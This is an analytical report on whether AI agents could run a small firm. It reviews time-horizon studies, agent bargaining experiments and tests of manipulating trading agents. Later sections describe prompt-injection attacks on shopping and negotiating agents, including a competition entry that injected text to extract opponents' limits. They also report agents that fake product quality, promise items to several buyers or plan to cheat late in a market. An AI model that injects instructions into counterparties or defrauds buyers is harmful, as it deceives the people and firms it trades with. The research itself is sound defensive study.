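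A task that seems messy to a person may not be harder for an agent. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of research papers, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of an agent built on o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report" when the file's name was "ARA report", so the agent often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will find a shop as confusing as its owner does.

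### Judging the whole job

METR's *Research Update* (2025) later tested how much automatic scoring overstates agents' abilities. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (give or take 19 points), about what its one-hour horizon would suggest. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and considered none good enough to add to the project without changes.

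All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, a third of the time the original job took. Submissions that failed the maintainers' tests had these other faults about as often, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. The projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent's scaffold was basic. METR suggests that agents may be worse at these softer goals but improving at them about as fast as at the core of the work, which would make the lag constant, but the study tested only one model and can't show whether this is true.

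METR's March 2026 follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, covered agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects in which tests decide whether an agent's fix works. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, though METR's researchers treat the second difference as statistically weaker.

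If the difference in rates is real, it is a slower trend in programming, where METR's own suite is most relevant. At 9.6 points a year, the gap would widen by about 19 points in two years. However, the agents could not revise their fixes after hearing a maintainer's objections, as a human programmer would, and METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. If a round of comments repaired most of the rejected fixes, the gap would matter little in a firm where somebody reads the agent's work, but an agent running a firm alone would have nobody to comment on its fixes.

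### Computer use and other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, makes the broadest comparison of rates. It reuses many models' public scores on nine existing benchmarks, each with some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR fitted the same curve as before to these scores, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, as many do, METR can't estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. It instead assumed the average steepness from its own suite and found the horizon that would reproduce the score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person one minute, the other half take 16 minutes, and a model scores 80%. With METR's assumed steepness, the model's horizon is 32 minutes. If the true curve were half as steep, the horizon would be about 128 minutes, and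 if it were twice as steep, about 20. The method works reasonably well when the horizon is near the middle of the benchmark's range of task lengths, but badly when it is far outside that range.

In scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were between 50 and a little over 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs as a person does, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use trails by 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's own estimate of about two years. For a shop that orders through a wholesaler's website, this gap would delay the use of an agent but not prevent it.

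The evidence for that constant lag is thin. It comes from only two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores and took human times from the length of demonstrations. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking was the main problem, one better tool might close much of the gap at once, although agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying text. METR writes that with so few short-horizon domains it can't tell whether they will catch up or stagnate.

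Rates did differ between some domains. The horizon doubled about every three months on a set of mathematics contest problems but only about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving. In video understanding, length hardly predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. METR concluded that a time horizon may be the wrong measure there.

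METR also notes that the most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. It expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain, but doesn't know whether this lowers time horizons by a constant factor or slows their growth. People may tend to publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to be fast, which would leave slower areas out of the comparison.

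Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans can distort the measured rate of progress. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates caused the difference. Four tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weak models mostly solve the easy tasks, so underestimating the times for those tasks made the models' horizons too short and later progress look faster.

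Witkin suspects the opposite error in METR's own suite, because a specialist might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors but save little time on the short ones. If a five-hour task really took one hour and a five-minute task still took five minutes, the two would be 3.6 doublings apart instead of 5.9, and the true doubling time would be about 65% longer. A suite of negotiations or staffing problems could have both errors, since nobody has much experience timing such work.

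Newer work gives better evidence that agents lag in computer use than that they improve there at the same rate as in software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark, sorts its tasks by how long they take a person. Of the tasks that take less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Of those that take more than two hours, 76% were hard. Longer tasks are still harder, but short tasks are not reliably easy. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that software trends carry over only partially and that progress will need improvements unrelated to length. This may be right, but the breakdown by human time measures agents at only one point in time, and a constant lag behind software could also produce it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still relied on METR's 2025 estimate in November. It attributes the software results to four conditions that software satisfies,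 and notes that computer use weakens one of them by replacing text with pixels and clicks.

In at least one clear case, the same kind of model has improved at two speeds. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days, about twice the 182 days it gives for METR's agents. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons grows roughly fourfold every two years. The two sets of tasks differ, which may explain some of the contrast, and *Think Fast* reports noisy signs that growth rates vary by domain. It limits how a model may work and doesn't test a business demand, but it shows that a doubling time depends on the conditions under which it is measured.

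### Why hour-long horizons have not automated hour-long work

Soon after METR's first study, Epoch AI asked why agents with a one-hour horizon had not taken over more of the tasks that take people less than an hour, such as writing emails. It acknowledged that people might be underusing the models, but gave three reasons it considered more fundamental.

Time horizons differ by domain. On the original OSWorld, people succeeded about 73% of the time on tasks with a median length of 112 seconds, while the best systems of spring 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time. But models could already find information in texts that would take a person days to read. Whether these differences reflect a constant lag or a slower trend depends on the domain.

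Reliability is another such demand. Epoch AI calculates that, on METR's curve, going from 50% to 99% success shortens a one-hour horizon about a hundredfold, to less than a minute. This is a rough extrapolation, and Epoch says it isn't sure what success rate most jobs require. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, requiring 99% reliability adds a constant lag of 6.6 doublings, or about 29 months at 131 days each, without slowing the trend.

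The remaining reason is that real tasks are hard to separate from one another. Epoch AI went through emails one of its staff had received and listed what an AI would have lacked when answering them. The difficulty was missing context rather than the writing. For an email about a possible job, the AI would not have known whether he was interested or when he was free. For a follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project, it would not have known what the two people had discussed. Cutting the work into smaller pieces doesn't help much, because doing each piece requires knowing about the others.

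Some of this is easy to fix, for instance by giving the agent access to a calendar. Recording conversations for the agent to consult is much harder, because it raises privacy and security problems and people would have to accept being recorded. This part of Epoch's argument describes a limit outside the agent, and it applies to small firms at least as much as to offices. For example, a wholesaler may write to ask whether a grocery wants the same order as last time, with the usual adjustment. The owner can answer in ten seconds, but an agent with a one-month horizon can't answer if the two of them agreed on the adjustment in person and nobody wrote it down.

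## Experiments in bargaining between agents

Suppose a wholesaler would sell a crate of tomatoes for anything above $20, and a grocery would pay up to $30. Those limits are the two sides' reservation prices. The $10 between them is the surplus, their combined gain from trading. At $24, the wholesaler gets $4 of the surplus and the grocery gets $6. If they can't agree, neither gains anything. Each limit is private information, so the other side has to guess it. A wholesaler who knew the grocery would go to $30 would hold out for $29.

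Bargaining involves finding a deal that leaves both sides better off and dividing the gain between them. An agent can get better at finding such deals no matter who it bargains with, much as it gets better at programming. But its share of the gain also depends on the other side, because every extra dollar for a grocery is a dollar less for its wholesaler.

### A strong agent against a weak one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market held in December 2025 among 69 employees of the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting the employees.

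Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know this. Afterwards they handed over the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets. More than 500 items had been listed there, and the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

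In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic compared what the same item sold for in different markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

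Overpaying by $2.45 on a $20 item is overpaying by about 12%. A grocery with a 3% margin would lose all its profit if it overpaid for stock by much less than that, about 5%. The overpayment would probably be smaller for tomatoes, which have a going rate, than for a used bicycle, which doesn't.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, deals made by Opus were rated 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, though a loss of two or three dollars on a used item would be hard for anyone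 to spot. A shopkeeper could ask other wholesalers for quotes, but one who didn't might learn only from the year's accounts that the shop's agent bargains badly.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an earlier study of agents in consumer markets, which also found that negotiating skill varied widely between models.

### Reaching a profitable agreement

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested bargaining over a supply contract, which is closer to business. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that it is low, so that the seller asks for less. The two sides take turns making offers, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds,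 and both get nothing if they never agree. The agents' instructions included all the formulas for profit but no advice on strategy.

The benchmark is the game's theoretical equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given what it has learned from the other's offers. In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer closes the deal in round one. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. With both kinds of buyer equally common and each side opening half the time, deals take an average of 1.25 rounds.

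Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Part of the delay came from sellers opening with offers of about 60 units, halfway between the two possible levels of demand. In theory, they should open with an offer that makes the buyer reveal the true level.

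More capable models found better deals. The providers' flagship models realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, while their older baseline models realised 91.0%. The gap was larger for contracts that lost money for one side, which the agents were told to refuse. Baseline models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations and mid-tier models in 0.6%, while flagship models never accepted them. Two older models that don't reason before answering made nearly all of these mistakes.

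This part of bargaining therefore seems to improve with models' general ability. But when an agent's instructions include every profit formula, the task is close to a math problem, a kind of problem developers already train models to solve. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has to work out what a crate of tomatoes is worth before bargaining over it.

The agents also had accommodating opponents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people in multiplayer trading games. Models playing each other gained about as much surplus as people playing each other. The models made cautious, generous proposals, which other models usually accepted. People made proposals that followed norms of fairness, and other players rejected them more often. Generous proposals do little harm when everyone makes them, but the comparison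 doesn't show how a generous model would do against a person who takes what it offers and asks for more.

### What delay costs

Liang and Xu model the loss from slow bargaining with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps with each further round. With a factor of 0.9, a $10 gain is worth $9 if the parties agree in round two and $8.10 in round three. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth $1.60 by round three. Liang and Xu gave each side a factor between 0.4 and 0.9 and told both agents what the factors were.

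After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the theoretical equilibrium. They lost between 25% and 39%, depending on how impatient the two sides were, though the study's abstract reports a loss from delay of 21 to 34%. Discounting also eliminated the flagship models' lead. They kept 65.3% and the baseline models 65.4%, because the flagships found better contracts but took half a round longer to agree on them.

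Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. These percentages don't measure what a real firm would lose, since two agents can finish three rounds in seconds. Delay would become expensive if a manager had to approve every offer, or if the tomatoes were already on the truck.

Agents that close deals quickly can also get worse terms. In the negotiation benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the model Doubao 2.0 Pro conceded early and finished in about two rounds when it opened as the seller, and it scored 0.55 for the surplus it captured. Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75, so a firm that chose between them by speed would have picked the worse bargainer.

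### When both sides get better agents

Anthropic's market shows that a better model gains against a weaker one. But agents may not keep getting better terms as models improve, because the counterparty can upgrade too. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, and each model with itself, so their data allow a direct test. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

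| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

If only the buyer upgrades to the stronger model, its share of the surplus rises by about 10 points. If the seller upgrades too, the buyer gets 37.9%, four points less than when both had the weaker model. The total surplus hardly changed between mixed and matched pairs, so the buyer has paid for a better model without gaining from it. The buyer would have done even worse, at 35.2%, if it had kept the weaker model while the seller upgraded.

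Project Deal's prices show a similar pattern. Replacing Haiku with Opus on the selling side raises the price by $2.68, and replacing it on the buying side lowers the price by $2.45. If both sides switch, the price rises by 23 cents, assuming the two effects add up, as Anthropic's statistical model does. In the raw averages, Opus sellers also got less from Opus buyers ($18.63) than from Haiku buyers ($24.18). But those averages cover different goods, and less than half of the $5.55 gap remains when the item is held constant.

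How the surplus is divided therefore depends on the opponent, as in the chess-style calculation where two players who improve equally stay level. A grocery that knows its agent has a longer time horizon on software tasks can predict little about the prices the agent will get unless it also knows what the wholesaler is using.

General ability also does not reliably predict who wins. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different providers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Qwen3-Max was about as good as the other flagships at finding efficient contracts, but it was weak at selling even against itself, with the buyer taking 91.4% of the surplus. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got the larger share whether it was buying or selling, so a firm comparing two models from one provider might never discover that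 a rival's model would beat both.

The instructions mattered even more than the model. In the pairings of the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share was about 67% when its instructions made it the patient side and about 26% when they made it the impatient side. A firm and its supplier can each change their own agent's instructions without waiting for a better model.

The flagships were already close to the maximum on this contract, so there is no sign of a slower trend in finding profitable deals. This is weak evidence about the rate of improvement, though, because Liang and Xu compared roughly three generations of models on one kind of task. They also did not time people on it, so their results can't provide a doubling time to compare with METR's.

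### Which strategies won

In February 2025, an MIT-led research group held a competition to find out which strategies work best between agents (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament. Including the preliminary round, the agents held 180,098 negotiations. The organisers scored them on their own gains, the two sides' joint gains, the impression they left on the counterparty, and speed.

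A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, but in completed deals that covered several issues, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but reached them less often.

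MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the AI agents entered in a negotiation competition. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and opponents kept walking away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it had learned to get as much as possible out of the deal, which worked well. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote notes, hidden from its opponents, on its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection (planting text that the other agent takes for an instruction) to make opponents disclose the offers they were prepared to make.

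Warm agents did well partly because the scoring rewarded agents for leaving a good impression. They also won more for themselves once failed negotiations counted, because their counterparts were less likely to walk away. MIT Sloan likens the result to Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which cooperative strategies did best at the prisoner's dilemma. The mechanism must be different, though, because Axelrod's players met the same opponent many times and could return a favour, whereas these agents treated every negotiation as a single encounter.

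Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, according to Jared Curhan, one of Vaccaro's co-authors, whom Walsh quotes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. For example, a wholesaler that is a grocery's only source of fresh milk can be rude without losing the grocery's business.

Project Deal seems to contradict the competition on how much instructions matter. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively neither sold more nor got significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. But each of the 69 participants gave instructions only in a short interview, while the competitors had days to test and refine theirs. The competition compared instructions but not models, so it doesn't show which matters more.

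### Persuading people

The experiments so far leave open whether agents lag behind people in social skills, but one large study suggests they don't lag in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

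A test with real money gave a similar result. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Earlier AI systems had been no more persuasive than ordinary people on average, and one built for debating could not match professional debaters. Within a few years, AI systems have therefore gone from mediocre to better than experts at a social skill that METR's suite doesn't test. This is a reason not to assume that social demands must hold agents back.

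This result applies only partly to bargaining, because the models won by writing longer replies much faster than people can. They wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had spent a further eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A wholesaler's agent can read and write as quickly as the grocery's, so this advantage should largely disappear between two agents. Long replies may not help against a human wholesaler either, since a busy one may not read past the first line.

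The people in the study also had little reason to resist. They were paid volunteers who lost nothing by agreeing, except part of a £1 bonus in the charity experiment, whereas a wholesaler who gives way on price loses money on every crate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that the models' advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

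### Dealing with the same supplier for years

All of these bargaining experiments stop testing the agents once they reach a deal. Project Deal's traders were colleagues who brought in their snowboards and ping-pong balls as promised. In Liang and Xu's game, the payoffs follow automatically from the contract. A grocery still has to deal with its wholesaler after they settle on a price, for example when half the strawberries arrive bruised or the grocery needs an extra week to pay. The wholesaler's response depends partly on how the grocery treated it the last time something went wrong. No agent in these experiments had to decide whether to overlook a mistake to protect next year's terms.

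Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings could change their results. Warmth might build trust over time, or agents that remember past encounters might do best by alternating between warmth and firmness. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that persuasion alone is a poor basis for a long relationship. The models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and their effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

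Bargaining power also shifts over the years, as suppliers close and new ones open. Liang and Xu gave neither side an alternative buyer or seller, so their agents never had to judge whether a threat to leave was credible. Power varied only with each side's patience, and the agents made too little use of it. When the seller was far more patient, in theory the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus, but the AI buyers got 40%. When the buyer was more patient, it got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four earlier models with human negotiators, also found that the models took little account of leverage, whereas people adapted to it smoothly. An owner would want an agent to press harder when a second wholesaler opens nearby, and to give way sooner when the only remaining wholesaler is losing patience.

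A long relationship also reveals private information. In *TERMS-Bench*, the choice of bargaining agent explained two to eight times as much of the variation in behaviour as the type of counterparty did. An agent that concedes in much the same way to everyone is easy to predict. After fifty weekly orders, a wholesaler could have a good idea of the grocery's reservation price from the offers the grocery's agent had accepted and refused, while a trader in a one-week office market has little time to learn a counterparty's.

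## Experiments in deceiving and manipulating trading agents

If a grocery would pay up to $30 for a crate of tomatoes, a wholesaler who holds out for $29 is bargaining hard, but the grocery still gains a dollar. Manipulation can leave the grocery worse off than no deal, for instance if the wholesaler sells it rotting tomatoes as first-grade. The usual methods are false credentials, invented facts, fake reviews and emotional pressure. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

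The boundary between fraud and ordinary bargaining is blurry, because bargainers routinely bluff. Few traders would call it fraud when a buyer understates demand, as buyers could in Liang and Xu's supply game. A rough test is whether the agent would have accepted the deal if it had known the facts.

### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals for customers and others sold them for restaurants. They gave each customer's agent a request for one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. A parallel version used contractors instead of restaurants.

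To test whether they could manipulate the agents, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. Some descriptions claimed awards the business had never won, some cited many satisfied customers who didn't exist, some made alarming claims about rivals, and some contained prompt injections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic almost completely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injections often led OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also worked on the two small models.

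Every model, including those that resisted lies, favoured whichever offer arrived first. The first offer won 60 to 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A wholesaler could exploit this without lying, by answering every enquiry instantly and quoting a high price.

Longer lists of search results also hurt the customers. Going from three results to a hundred cut their total gains by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning. The loss was smallest, at 4%, with GPT-4o, which was one of the easiest models to manipulate.

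Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. The test's market was also static. Nobody learned from earlier purchases, so a manipulative restaurant could not drop a tactic that failed and reuse one that worked.

### Stories that a person would dismiss

Members of the same team tried stranger tactics the following May in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller values each bean at $4 and the buyer values it at $8, so any price in between benefits both. The researchers count a sale below $4 as a loss for the seller, who would have done better to walk away.

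To get beyond the tricks people usually think of, researchers had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects, into about 30,000 negotiating ploys. Many of the ploys rely on a made-up rule, emergency or technical limit.

In 1,000 negotiations without ploys, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 never made a losing deal with a copy of itself. When the buyer used the ploys, GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues mention a similar pattern with the newer GPT-5.4 in companion work they had not yet published.

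The models were good at resisting familiar tactics such as appeals to authority. The researchers suspect that developers train models to resist tactics that work on people, which leaves the models unprepared for stories that a person would dismiss. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, shopkeepers will be poor at predicting what will fool their agents.

The measure is also lenient, because a seller talked down from $6 to $4.10 still counts as safe despite losing 95% of its profit on the bean.

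### Which agents cheat, and what stops them

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to cheat, whereas the researchers in the coffee market experiment supplied the dishonest tactics. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Only the seller knew a product's true quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's past ratings.

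In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could then pay $1 to challenge the deposit-backed claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. The table shows what each side gains or loses on one item.

| What the seller does | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | +$4 | +$4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | +$1 | +$1 |
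| Sells low quality as high | +$6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a deposit, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | +$3 |

With ratings alone, sellers earn the most by cheating. With a deposit, cheating earns a seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the probability that a buyer challenges a false claim. Honest high-quality sales earn $4, so cheating earns less when p is above one quarter.

Adding deposits reduced fake sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains almost doubled. Together these gains rose by $1,100, mostly because sellers made more high-quality goods. Turning 32 fakes into honest high-quality sales would have added only about $190.

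Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit weak reputation systems of their own accord. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them said they intended to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer matter. But the instructions made profit the sellers' only goal and explicitly allowed them to advertise any quality they liked. Even with those incentives, only 13% of sales were fake.

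The experiment also gave ratings little chance to work. Buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on sale, and they did, so no seller lost a customer because of a bad rating. A grocery that can choose between wholesalers would punish a dishonest one more than these buyers did.

Financial pressure had a less clear effect. When sellers could exchange messages, some of which described rising fees, debts or a price war, fakes under ratings alone fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Deposits almost eliminated fakes under fees and debts but made little difference in the price war (8.0 against 9.8). The price-war result could be noise, since there were five runs per condition and they varied a lot.

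Newer models also try to sell the same item twice. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, then put each of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, every model tried to promise an item to more than one buyer. Some of this may be carelessness, because the platform doesn't reserve an item when its seller accepts an offer.

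Under those instructions, 15.4% of the sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. When Wang and colleagues told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% overall and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers had never held. A deal is complete only when both sides confirm it, so the buyers' agents had approved these purchases, but their approval is less damning because they had no way to inspect shipped goods first.

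### One fraudster with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested buyers against a more persistent fraudster. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and the fraudster controls up to nine of the sellers. These sellers describe poor cars as better ones, using different writing styles. When a seller's rating falls too low, the fraudster replaces that seller with a new identity that starts with a good rating.

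With three fraudulent sellers out of twelve, the fraudster took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six. The economist George Akerlof argued in his work on the market for "lemons" that honest sellers lose business when buyers can't tell who is honest. The buyers made little systematic use of the ratings, although honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and fraudulent ones scored 0.4 to 0.5.

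A second simulated market involves no deception. Five firms sell the same product for a year, and each customer compares three of them and buys from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut one another until 87% went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt, and the survivors then charged more than three times their costs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed. Letting customers compare all five firms made bankruptcies more common, even when every firm had instructions not to sell below cost. Because these harms to firms and customers can occur without fraud, rules against deception would not prevent them.

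### Whether better models resist better

Two larger tests focus on prompt injection. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, some of them in online shopping and finance. An attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. The other test, *INFUSE* (2026), covers 19 models, and on average 19.6% of its attacks succeeded. The table gives two contrasting results from each test, including the coffee market.

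| Test | What counts as success | A resistant model | A vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Seller accepts a loss | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.2% | Qwen3-4B, 17.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Harmful act, usually concealed from the user | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Injection compromises the agent | Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.4% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, 41.9% |

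Very small models generally resist manipulation poorly, but among larger ones, capability is a weak guide to resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest loss rate in the coffee market, so resisting one kind of manipulation may not imply resisting another.

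Newer models aren't always more resistant either. In *INFUSE*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which fell for 33.8% of attacks. In the used-car market, buyers using Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 lost more to the fraudster than buyers using Gemini 3 Flash did. But Gemini also wrote all the sellers' listings, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

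Karten and colleagues say that model size does not predict their overall score. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.57, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.35. But the score also includes profits and bankruptcies from the price-war market, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easy to deceive.

In Microsoft's market, GPT-4o gave in to most manipulation tactics, but GPT-4.1, released the following year, resisted them. This is the clearest improvement between model generations under one protocol. Two models from one company are too few to estimate a rate of improvement that could be compared with METR's doubling time. Both models also faced the same fixed list of tactics, whereas a real fraudster would have looked for new ones once GPT-4.1 came out.

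### Why an average success rate misleads

Even a 1% success rate can be a significant weakness, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
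|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Halving the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the chance of a breach in 100 attempts from 63% to 39%. The attacker can raise it back to 63% by making 200 attempts.

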